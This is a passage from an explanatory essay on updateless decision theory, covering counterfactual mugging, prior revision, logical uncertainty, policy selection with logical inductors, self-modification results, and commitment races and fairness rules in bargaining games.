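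In Pettigrew's view, a new possibility often ends that authority, because the person realises that she would have started with different credences if she had known of it. She may then set a new prior over the enlarged range of possibilities and update it on all her evidence. The change is usually local. Someone who discovers a new political position may rethink Jan's politics, but she has no reason to rethink how many white rhinos are left in the wild. New evidence is less disruptive because people can usually consider it in advance, which they can't do with a specific new idea.

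Macé and colleagues recommend almost exactly the first half of this procedure, but their agent does not go on to update. Pettigrew also thinks there is no rule about when a prior ought to lose its authority, and that this is simply something that happens to people. However, he thinks rationality sometimes requires a change, as when someone has divided all her credence among possibilities that turn out not to be the only ones. If she kept those credences, she would accept bets that might lose her money and could not make her any. Alice was certain that the predictor was normal, so she has to revise her credences, but Pettigrew gives no rule for what *p* should be. If two politicians had been certain that nobody would threaten a known refuser and then thought of committed threateners, both would have to revise their credences. One might adopt a new prior that favours paying and the other one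 that favours refusing, and by Pettigrew's standards both could be rational.

### One coin, week after week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that agents using updateless decision theory (UDT) should revise their priors more freely than this. It begins with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. The coin has landed tails and the agent pays Omega $100. A week later Omega returns and asks for another $100 on the same coin toss, and it will do so every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

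| Weeks of paying | Total lost on tails | Total gained on heads | Expected value before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |
| 520 (ten years) | $52,000 | $5,200,000 | $2,574,000 |
| *n* | $100*n* | $10,000*n* | $4,950*n* |

The totals count every dollar equally. Demski discounts later payments so that an endless series has a finite value, but this does not change the choice. Judged from before the toss, each payment is as good a bargain as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much to benefit a world that never existed.

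Open-mindedness, as Macé and colleagues define it, gives the agent no grounds to stop. By the hundredth week the agent has thought of no new possibilities, and it has no reason to think that the prior for a fair coin should have been anything other than 0.5. To justify stopping, Demski needs another reason to revise the prior.

One of Demski's suggestions is to treat the agent's policy as a bargain between the different ways the world might have turned out, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. The weight of each branch then depends on the bargain, so a fair coin might not count as 50–50. In Demski's example, the agent starts with $500 and Omega will visit five times. The bargain sets the number of payments to maximize the product of the two branches' final wealth, as in the Nash rule for dividing land.

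| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the average pays all five times, while an agent that follows the bargain pays only twice. The bargain's result fits the feeling that paying once or twice is reasonable but paying forever is not. Demski describes the analysis as a toy, and it depends heavily on his assumption that both branches get nothing if they fail to agree. The tails branch could instead refuse and keep its $500. If the bargain starts from there, every payment leaves that branch worse off, so it agrees to none, and the heads branch has nothing to offer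 in return. Demski acknowledges this difficulty and supposes that the payments might be part of a larger bargain.

The same result follows without any bargaining. Maximizing the product of the two amounts is the same as maximizing the average of their logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent with a 50–50 prior would also stop at two payments if it valued money logarithmically, with each extra dollar mattering less the richer it was. But if every dollar matters equally, no fixed credence in heads singles out two payments. The agent should pay every time if its credence is above 1/101 and never if it is below, and at exactly 1/101 any number of payments is equally good.

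Commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* were mostly unpersuaded by the repetition. One asked why repetition matters if the bargain depends on the size of the stakes, since a single larger mugging would do as well. Another compared the case to a mugging in which Omega comes once and asks for a recurring payment. A third expected to live another 50 years and was happy to pay throughout. At $100 a week, that would total about $260,000, against $26 million on heads. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

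### Priors that prevent learning

He thought another of his examples made the point better. Suppose an agent's prior gives credence 0.5 each to ending up on Earth and ending up in Lizard World. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on current beliefs when on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. By the agent's prior, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses if the reward is more than $4,950.

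This resembles the earlier case of No-mega, but Demski uses it to make a point about learning. An agent that updates would soon stop worrying about lizards, whereas an updateless agent could live on Earth for a century and still give Lizard World the same weight as on its first day. Lowering the prior to 0.001 only raises the reward needed to sway the agent, to just under $5 million. To learn about the world, agents usually need a broad prior, which gives some credence to many strange possibilities, so an updateless agent might obey imaginary lizards forever.

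A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that every Bayesian agent has this problem. For example, someone might be convinced that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples. The reader thought the remedy was a reasonable prior, which philosophy would have to find. Demski answered that an agent that updates has better defences, because evidence and correction can reduce its credence in such a god, whereas nothing an updateless agent experiences can reduce the weight it gives Lizard World. Someone else pointed out that for every world that rewards a policy, there may be another that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case but doubted that all such rewards and punishments would cancel out.

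Demski's main argument concerns uncertainty about which prior is correct. He imagines designers who have given an AI exactly the right goals and have to choose its prior. They want it to use humanity's prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. If using the wrong one would lead to catastrophe, they would want the AI to find out which is right and use that one from then on. Demski thinks that people are in a similar position, still learning which prior they endorse, and that they should therefore revise it as they learn.

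One commenter doubted that this calls for any departure from ordinary updateless theory. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation will show which is which. An updateless agent can adopt the policy "do the calculation, then open the right envelope". Demski himself had made much the same point to MacAskill about the sandwiches.

Demski replied that the answer fails for hypotheses he calls nosy neighbours, which also place value on what happens in other possible worlds. Suppose an AI gives equal credence to two worlds. In one, puppies are what matters, and filling the world with them is worth 90. In the other, rainbows are what matters, and filling the world with them is worth 100. The AI will find out which world it is in. The last column below gives the values if both worlds count equally under each hypothesis.

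| Policy | Average value if each hypothesis concerns only its own world | Average value if each concerns both worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 0 | 95 |

The AI does best in the middle column by learning what matters and acting on it, and in the last column by making rainbows regardless of what it learns. The commenter wasn't sure that such hypotheses made sense. This didn't bother Demski, because his complaint is that broad priors contain a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

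Demski considers removing it with a requirement he calls Eventual Learning. The agent still chooses a policy from an earlier standpoint, but that standpoint keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. For example, an agent could always choose from the beliefs it held a year ago. If Omega returned every week about the same coin toss, the agent would pay $5,200 over the first year and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would always pay, because its year-old beliefs would never include the latest result.

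Demski does not claim that rationality requires such revision. An imaginary critic in his post raises the main objection, which is that an agent that will eventually update has reason to rewrite itself now so that it never does. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself too, and that if people can see that such an agent has trouble learning, the agent may see it as well. A commenter wrote that no agent can be perfectly faithful to its prior and also learn, since learning eventually means giving up the concern for worlds that did not happen.

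The politician would do quite well at first if she made decisions using her beliefs from a year earlier. Those beliefs would leave out the letter that came this morning but include nearly everything she knows about blackmailers, and she would correct a mistaken count of committed threateners within about a year. But after a year, the beliefs she used would also include the letter's arrival, and paying would then look better than refusing. A responsive threatener who understood this would threaten her anyway and set a deadline thirteen months away.

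## Mathematical and strategic knowledge as part of current beliefs

An agent's beliefs also change when it thinks, even if it sees nothing new. The politician's beliefs from a year ago include neither the letters she has seen since then nor the calculations she has done. If she should set aside some of what she has seen, perhaps she should also set aside some of what she has worked out.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that most theories of rational choice avoid this problem by assuming logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent can do every relevant calculation before it chooses, so it has no earlier, less informed view of mathematics to return to. Real agents have such a view from before they did the calculation.

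*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's follow-up to his original post, replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega has worked out that this digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent it expected to pay on an even digit. An agent who has never calculated the digit has a credence of about 0.5 that it is odd, so a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, just as it did with the coin. Once she has checked the digit, paying only loses her $100.

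The case for committing in advance seems as strong as it was with the coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers someone who can't compute the millionth digit of pi but has to write a decision procedure now for an agent that will be able to compute it by the time Omega arrives. If her credence is 0.5, she would probably want the agent to pay even when it has a proof that it has lost.

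### Forgetting the digit and forgetting arithmetic

Now suppose Omega uses the second decimal digit of pi. Pi begins 3.14, so the digit is even and Omega asks for $100. Paying makes sense only if the agent judges the bet from beliefs under which the digit has more than a 1/101 chance of being odd. To get back to such beliefs, the agent has to forget more than the digits it learned at school. Archimedes proved that pi lies between 223/71 and 22/7 (roughly 3.1408 and 3.1429), so anyone who remembers those limits can tell that the digit is 4. Someone who forgets the limits can find them again by measuring polygons. An agent that forgets enough geometry to be unsure of the digit may no longer know what pi is, and if it also forgets arithmetic, it can't calculate that the bet is worth $4,950.

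In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says he wants an agent to ignore enough mathematics to pay Omega, but not so much that it fails to understand the problem and acts randomly. He sees no natural line between the two. In his example, a mugging depends on whether a large, random-looking number is prime. Many quick checks could raise or lower the agent's probability that the number is prime, and he asks how many the agent should use before deciding whether the gamble is worthwhile.

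Suppose the number is close to 10¹⁰⁰, where about one number in 230 is prime. Omega gives $10,000 if the number is prime and asks for $100 if it is not.

| What the agent has worked out | Credence that the number is prime | Expected value of a policy of paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is not divisible by 3 either | 1.30% | +$32 |
| Nor is it divisible by 5 | 1.63% | +$64 |
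| A full test shows that it is not prime | 0% | −$100 |

The agent should refuse on the first two lines, pay on the next two and refuse on the last. It might go through all five standpoints in under a minute without observing anything new. An ordinary coin toss separates "before" from "after", but nothing in this calculation marks one line as the right place to stop.

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit of pi. Since 0 is even, Omega would ask for $100 and explain that it would have paid $10,000 if 0 had been odd. Nesov answered that an agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one place, such as a procedure that computes digits of pi, so Omega can replace that procedure's output and see what the rest of the agent does. Knowledge of which numbers are even affects so much of an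 agent's thinking that a similar replacement would be very hard, though Nesov thought the idea still made sense.

The reader concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, or merely if a digit of pi were different. Omega's answer would depend on how somebody had programmed it. If so, no decision theory can be reflectively consistent across all such problems, because a large enough reward would always give an agent reason to rewrite itself to suit a particular Omega.

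The difficulty is worse if the agent checks Omega's claim. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* imagined that the digit is really odd, so Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. But an agent that verified the digit would have found that it was odd. If Omega only considers what the agent would do when told that the digit was even, with no chance to check, it can get a definite answer by running the agent with that message as input, as it would for a coin.

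*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes how surgery can lead Omega to reward agents for irrelevant details of how they think. Suppose the digit of pi is 1, and Omega pays agents that it predicts would pay if the digit were 0. One agent computes pi in a roundabout way that Omega's surgery misses. Inside Omega's simulation, this agent still believes that the digit is 1, recognises that something is wrong and pays. A second agent computes pi in the usual way, so the surgery convinces it that the digit is 0, and it refuses. Omega rewards only the first agent. The post argues that this makes the mugging an unfair problem.

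### A mugging with short, medium and long proofs

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* avoided surgery by writing the mugging as a pair of small programs that search for proofs, with a mathematical claim in place of the coin.

- The agent can search only short proofs.
- Omega can search proofs of medium length, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. The agent has a short proof of this.
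- Only a long proof can settle whether the coin claim is true.

If the coin claim is true, Omega asks for $100. If it is false, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided there is a medium-length proof of the statement "if the coin claim is true, the agent pays". For each act, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would receive in each case, adds the two amounts, and chooses the act with the highest total it can prove.

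The agent can prove that paying leads to −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, for a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if the agent proved that Omega would reward a refuser, for a total of $10,000. Suppose it found such a proof and refused. Omega's reward would require a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the coin claim is true. But Omega can also simulate the agent, which gives a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together, these would give a medium-length proof that the coin claim is false. That contradicts the assumption that only a long proof can settle the claim, so the agent never finds a proof that favours refusing, and it pays.

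The commenter noticed a gap in this apparent success for updateless reasoning. The agent doesn't know, as we do, that the coin claim is hard to settle, so as far as it can tell, there might be a medium proof that the claim is false. Since anything follows from a false assumption, there would then also be a medium proof that "if the coin claim is true, the agent pays", even for an agent that refuses. Omega would reward everybody, so refusing would be the better policy.

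To rule this out, the agent would need to prove that no medium proof leads to a contradiction, because a contradictory system could also prove the coin claim false. An agent limited to short proofs can't do that. It therefore never works out what would happen if it refused, and pays only because $9,900 is the best total it can prove. The commenter thought this was the main problem with muggings on logical coins. An agent too weak to settle the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, so it must allow that a medium proof might settle it.

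Demski replied that the agent could guess. Experience with similar problems, or the assumptions behind modern cryptography, might make it confident that a particular calculation is hard. Without grounds for that confidence, it should take seriously the possibility that Omega will easily work out how the coin lands. The commenter accepted that this might work for an agent that reasons with probabilities, and suggested that such an agent should spend a small fixed amount of time choosing a program to replace itself, then run that program.

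### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski had already described a similar method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The method uses a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a market in which many simple programs bet on statements, and the market prices are the probabilities. These prices become more sensible the longer the process runs.

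Let *n* be the total time the agent has for thinking, and let *f*(*n*) be some much shorter time. Policy selection has three steps:

1. Run the inductor for time *f*(*n*).
2. Use its credences at that point to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a rule for turning later credences into an action.
3. Keep running the inductor until time *n*, then do what the policy prescribes for the credences it has reached.

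The agent learns the digit of pi before it acts and can use that knowledge in any way its policy allows, but it doesn't use the knowledge to choose the policy. An agent that chose its policy before it could compute the digit therefore pays Omega. An agent using the same method refuses the demand in the letter about termites. It also takes only the closed box in Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the box's contents, as long as it chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice.

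The result depends on when the first stage ends. The table shows this for an invented agent that is slow at arithmetic and has an hour to think.

| When it chooses its policy | What it has worked out | Mugging on the 10,000th digit | Mugging on the second digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one second | Almost nothing reliable | Might do anything | Might do anything |
| After one minute | The rules, the expected values and the first few digits of pi | Pays | Refuses |
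| After an hour | The 10,000th digit | Refuses | Refuses |

Stopping after a minute works well for the distant digit. The agent would pay in the other mugging only if it chose its policy before it knew that pi begins 3.14, when its estimate of the bet's value might be wildly wrong. Demski accepts this trade-off, saying that to pay on coins that are easier to compute, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". Policy selection doesn't specify when to stop, and he calls it a "dirty trick" that happens to solve many problems at once.

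A reader of the post suggested adding an earlier stage to decide how to use the first one. That would let the agent adjust its stopping time to the problem, but somebody would still have to decide when the earliest stage should end. The reader also thought that an AI that stops too early might hand control to beings that we don't believe exist, while one that stops too late might miss opportunities to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

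Demski's other reservation is that the agent can't revise its policy. The policy may have the agent work out what better policies would do and copy them, but nothing guarantees this. He would have preferred a method that lets the agent keep thinking about which policy to use without giving it a reason to replace itself.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, describes a version called slow-learning policy selection, which gives up some of that consistency. A small agent, which thinks briefly, recommends policies to a big agent, which thinks for much longer. The small agent also learns, but more slowly. If it recommends paying in muggings, the big agent will keep paying for a long time after learning that it lost. Eventually the small agent learns this too, and may recommend refusing.

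Soto thinks that real agents resemble this more than they resemble perfectly updateless ones. He also thinks that any problem the method can't solve is unsolvable in principle, because an agent can't both use a piece of information and leave it out. He does not prove this, but the method eventually corrects bad early policies. It has the same weakness as an agent that acts on year-old beliefs, since a threatener can wait for the small agent to catch up.

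### Whose ignorance counts

An agent that settles on a stopping time still has to consider how Omega picked the mathematical fact. In the exchange under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter imagined Omega saying that it would have paid if the second prime number had been 4 instead of 3. The commenter then described an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and offers rewards if they are true. The agent may give such a statement a credence of 0.5, but it should still refuse, because this kind of Omega always asks for money and never pays.

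Suppose the agent assigns probability *s* to dealing with a searcher of this kind, and 1 − *s* to dealing with an Omega that picks true and false statements equally often. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 × (1 − *s*) − 100*s* dollars, which is positive until *s* reaches about 0.98. If both stakes were $100, the expected value would be zero when the agent is certain that Omega is fair, and negative for any *s* above zero.

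The way an honest Omega chooses its questions can also change the odds. In a discussion of *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, a commenter proposed asking why Omega used this number, instead of what would follow if the number were different. If Omega tends to use the first digit of an enormous tower of exponents, Benford's law makes low digits more likely than high ones, and the chance of an odd digit is about 61%. If Omega uses distant digits of pi, the chance is about 50%. The agent can be uncertain about these ordinary facts without imagining that arithmetic is different.

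This approach doesn't help when the agent knows the relevant fact and the predictor does not. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that is much more powerful than the agent, except that the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1 and the predictor thinks both equally likely. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. If the reward is $1,000, then by the predictor's credences, taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1,010 = $507.50, while always taking $10 is worth $10. But an agent that has always known that the bit is 0 expects to get $5 less from the first policy than from always taking $10.

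Reflective consistency gives the agent a reason to calculate from its own prior rather than the predictor's, but the predictor's method still affects which knowledge the agent can safely use. *Doubts about Updatelessness* shows this with a mugging that pays $2 if a bit is 1 and costs $1 if it is 0. Before the mugging, the agent may look at an auxiliary bit that matches the first bit 75% of the time.

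Always paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Looking at the auxiliary bit and paying only when it is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625. So the agent gains by looking if the bit stays the same when Omega considers how the mugging might otherwise have gone. If Omega lets the bit vary too, the agent should choose its policy before looking. The post's general advice is to choose a policy only after learning everything that the predictor's counterfactual holds fixed.

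In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport reach a similar conclusion with a biased coin. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. An agent with a policy of paying loses $10 on heads and gains $100 on tails. The agent initially considers every bias equally likely, so after ten heads in ten tosses, its credence in another head is 11/12. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, paying is worth 100/12 − 110/12, or about −$0.83, so the agent refuses. If Omega also considers what the agent would do after every other sequence it might have seen, the practice tosses make no difference, and the agent pays as it would for a fair coin.

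### Threats the agent can work out for itself

Knowledge about a rival can also be mathematical. Suppose the politician faces 30 threateners that are computer programs with public code, of which two are committed and 28 are responsive. If she chooses a policy before examining any of them, refusing loses her an average of 0.67 units per program and paying loses her 1, so she refuses. But if she first runs one of the programs, sees it output a threat, and treats that output as settled, refusing loses her 10 units and paying only 1, so she pays.

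She has received no letter and has only worked out what a known program does when it runs, but she has repeated the reasoning that made her pay everyone under Reading A. A responsive program that can predict this will threaten her. It would not have threatened her if she had chosen her policy before doing the calculation.

With policy selection, she could decide early on to check instead whether each program would threaten someone known to refuse. Her later self could do the calculation, pay the two committed programs and refuse the other 28. That would cut her losses to 2 units for every 100 people she meets. It would also give owners a reason to make their programs committed, just as paying anyone who had given a lawyer irrevocable instructions gave people a reason to give such instructions.

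General knowledge of game theory can have the same effect as reading a rival's code. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver gains by committing only if her credence that the other driver has already committed is below 0.1. If her credence is 0.05, committing is worth 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45 and waiting is worth −0.05. After more thought, she notices that the other driver has the same reason to commit early, and she raises her credence to 0.3. Now committing is worth −2.3 and waiting is worth −0.3, so she waits, and swerves if he has committed. If he can foresee this reasoning, he commits because he expects her to swerve.

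*The Commitment Races problem* says that agents must decide how long to think about game theory, and about what various programs would output, before they commit. If the driver stops thinking at 0.05, the other driver can't exploit her second thoughts. But if he also stops at 0.05, they crash. She could try to study everything except her rivals, but much of what she learns about incentives will also be evidence of what they have probably done.

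### When an updateless agent keeps its own rule

If thinking can leave an agent worse off, the agent may want to change how it will decide later. *Understanding Trust* identifies conditions under which an updateless agent does not want to make such a change. Demski and his co-authors call a property of an agent "tiling" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. In their model, a policy assigns an action to each observation, and some actions modify the agent by fixing how it will respond to certain other observations. They describe their three main results as mathematical sketches.

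| Result | Decision rule | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once | Two policies that produce the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility |
| 2 | UDT1.0, Dai's 2009 theory, which chooses one action at a time | The assumption in result 1; and if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of its actions taken singly |
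| 3 | UDT1.0 | Modifying a response is worth the same as already having that response; each modification changes only one response and can't set off others; the agent's separate choices fit together; it knows that it follows UDT1.0; and it values its best future choice at least as highly as if it knew what that choice would be |

In each case, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For UDT1.1, the proof is that any policy that includes self-modification can be matched by one that behaves the same way outwardly without it. If only outward behaviour matters, the two policies are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. The paper describes this as unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

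UDT1.0 chooses separately each time, so it needs the assumption about single actions. The paper illustrates this with an agent that must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If its credence is *r* that its other choice will be red, pressing red is worth 5*r* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*). It therefore presses red when *r* is above 2/3, although two greens would be better, and would gain by changing itself into a UDT1.1 agent. The paper concedes that its second result depends too heavily on assuming such cases away.

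The third result is the most informative, because the agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only which rule it will follow. But it must not underestimate how good its later choice will be. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent also relies on probabilities about its own probabilities, which creates technical problems that the paper leaves open.

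These results support the claim that reflective consistency favours updateless theories, but only for agents that judge changes by the prior they already have. The politician could satisfy every assumption and still be stuck with the mistaken figure she had at 25.

The results also don't yet cover an agent that is still working out its mathematics. The early credences of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so the authors call its prior "terrible". They want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps, as it does after the practice tosses when Omega holds them fixed. But it isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. They propose using the agent's complete list of credences, though a statement describing that list is far longer than any statement to which the inductor has yet assigned a probability. They describe a modified form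 of logical induction that deals with the length, and conjecture, but have not proved, that UDT1.0 would work for such agents under further conditions.

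## Several agents with different beliefs: fairness rules, delayed commitments and bargaining

An updateless agent may be content with its own rule and still meet an agent whose rule conflicts with that rule. In 2024, Martín Soto argued that this problem will probably persist. Each agent must decide in advance which information its later actions will depend on, and agents may have different beliefs when they decide.

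He explains the trade-off with the game of Chicken. A driver who plans to react to the other car avoids a crash but invites the other driver to exploit her, while one who plans to ignore it risks a crash. Which plan is better depends on what sort of driver she faces, and she has to judge that before she finds out.

Suppose, as before, that a driver who swerves alone loses 1, the other driver gains 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. Let *c* be one driver's credence that the other will keep going whatever she does. She gives the rest of her credence to the possibility that he predicts her policy and swerves if she never would. A policy of never swerving has an expected value of (1 − *c*) × 1 − 10*c*, or 1 − 11*c*. A policy of reacting to him has a value of −1, because both sorts of driver then keep going and she swerves. Never swerving is therefore better when *c* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.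 If Ann starts with a credence of 0.05 and Bea with 0.1, both resolve never to swerve, and they crash. If Bea had started with 0.3, she would have swerved and lost only 1. Their shared decision theory doesn't specify which credence to start with.

Soto argues that if the agents learned everything first and decided afterwards what to use, their procedure for deciding would depend on everything they had learned, and an opponent could exploit that dependence. If the procedure didn't depend on what they had learned, the agents would be updateless.

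Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, since they react to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. The only exception he allowed was an opponent who punishes people for having learned something, and who loses by doing so. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and that their priors may favour acting on current beliefs in many situations. But they must still choose those situations in advance. If Ann and Bea have both resolved not to react to what they see, they will crash even though each can see the other's car coming.

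One of Soto's readers suggested a general rule under which agents act on whatever they have worked out by thinking and are updateless only about what they observe. Such agents would never have a reason to stop thinking, and the reader was willing to accept that they would lose a few counterfactual muggings that depend on digits of pi. Soto doubted that anyone can separate the two kinds of knowledge sharply. He also pointed out that an agent following this rule would be safe only if other agents didn't exploit it, and that it would have to use its prior to judge how likely that was.

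### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He illustrates a better response with the Ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing.

Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 10 units, and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If she accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will keep 9 or more. If she refuses every offer below 5, he has no reason to offer less, but she gets nothing whenever someone offers her 4. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but not often enough for the proposer to gain by making it. When he tries to keep *k* units, with *k* above 5, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*k*. His expected share is then slightly below *k* × 5/*k*, which is 5.

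| Proposer keeps | Chance that she accepts | Proposer's expected share | Her expected share | Average amount lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Just under 83% | Just under 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | Just under 71% | Just under 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | Just under 63% | Just under 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | Just under 56% | Just under 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

To follow this rule, she has to know what the proposer stands to gain and what would be fair, but she doesn't have to estimate how many proposers are committed. She responds in the same way to someone who resolved years ago always to keep 6 and to someone who merely hopes she will let him keep it. The politician had a lot of trouble estimating how many threateners were committed, so not needing such an estimate is a considerable advantage.

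Samin recommends the same method for threats. A threatener's fair gain is zero, because he should have left his target alone. The letters described earlier cost $30 each and ask for $100. If the politician pays slightly less than 30% of the time, a threatener loses money, so responsive threateners leave her alone. She still loses about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 units for each committed threatener.

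| Committed threateners per 100 people | Loss per meeting if she always refuses | If she pays just under 30% of the time | If she always pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

Paying some of the time is better than always refusing, however many threateners are committed. But if committed threateners make up more than about 4% of people, she would do better to pay every time. She therefore needs to estimate how common they are to tell whether the rule is worth following, though she doesn't need the estimate to follow it.

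She also has to know how much the threatener stands to lose. If she has no idea, Samin advises her to refuse. In Chicken, tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves is worth an average of 0 to each driver. Against someone who never swerves, she should swerve slightly less than 10 times in 11, so that he averages less than 0. This loses her about 1.8 units on average. In Samin's version, a crash loses each driver 100 units and driving on alone gains 5, so she can swerve about 97% of the time and still leave the other driver worse off than if he had agreed to the coin toss.

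The rule is harder to apply when the proposer can't tell responders apart. Suppose one responder in ten always accepts when the proposer keeps 6. If the other nine accept with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects about 5.1 from asking for 6, more than from a fair offer. To remove this gain, the nine would have to accept only about 81% of the time. If half of all responders always accepted, the other half would have to accept less than 67% of the time. A responder using the rule therefore needs some idea of how many others always accept.

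### Honest disagreements about fairness

The proposer may sincerely think that he deserves 6 units because he did more of the work. If the responder thinks 5 is fair, she still refuses about one time in six. If she makes the offer instead and proposes 5 each, he thinks she is taking 1 unit too many, so he refuses about one time in five. Together they lose an average of 1.7 units in the first case and 2 in the second, even though neither is trying to cheat the other.

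Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed an earlier, deterministic version of the rule. Two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Over the four rounds, they get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting.

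The first program's fairness rule gives each program 12, but the second's gives itself 13 and the first 11. If the first program accepted 11, other programs would have a reason to adopt fairness rules that favour themselves. But it can safely accept a bargain that gives it 10 and its opponent 11, because the opponent would have got 12 by agreeing with it about fairness. Both still do better than if they always defected. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the idea to games with more players, in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploiting it.

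A commenter on the 2013 post proposed a less wasteful method, in which each program receives whatever its opponent considers fair for it. In the same example, the first program would get 11 and the second 12, instead of 10 and 11. But a program's payoff would no longer depend on its own idea of fairness, so it could demand a very unequal division without losing anything. Another commenter imagined "pirates", who, when several outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worst for the other player. Yudkowsky's version gives even pirates a reason to be fair, because they lose a little whenever they make an unfair demand, but it can do this only by wasting something in honest disagreements too.

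### Does the rule generalise?

Wei Dai doubted that the answer to one simple game could solve commitment races. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to incorporate Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. He thought the solution might instead be for everyone to race as cleverly as they could, or some messy mixture of racing and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't solve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution would need, and those properties ruled out some proposals he considered naive.

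Soto objects that Yudkowsky's rule assumes the other player will adapt to it. A proposer who thinks a 7–3 split is fair could instead refuse to adapt and hope that the responder will. The responder gets 3 if she adopts his standard, but only about 2.1 on average if she keeps her own. He could also punish people according to how far their standards differ from his. This would give her even more reason to give in, and each player would then be trying to train the other.

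Yudkowsky denied that highly intelligent agents would compete in this way. He expected them to decide in ways that give nobody a reason to try to be the more sophisticated player. Soto accepted that they might decide this way, but asked why it was likely. An agent that initially believed most others would simulate it and then adapt would have good reason to be stubborn. If two agents started with that belief, neither would adapt.

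### Making information harmless

Another of Soto's readers proposed choosing a decision rule under which information never harms the agent, so the agent would never give anything up to avoid learning something. If an agent expects to do worse once it knows that its opponent has committed, it must be planning to misuse that knowledge, and it can change its plan. At worst, it can do what it would have done without knowing.

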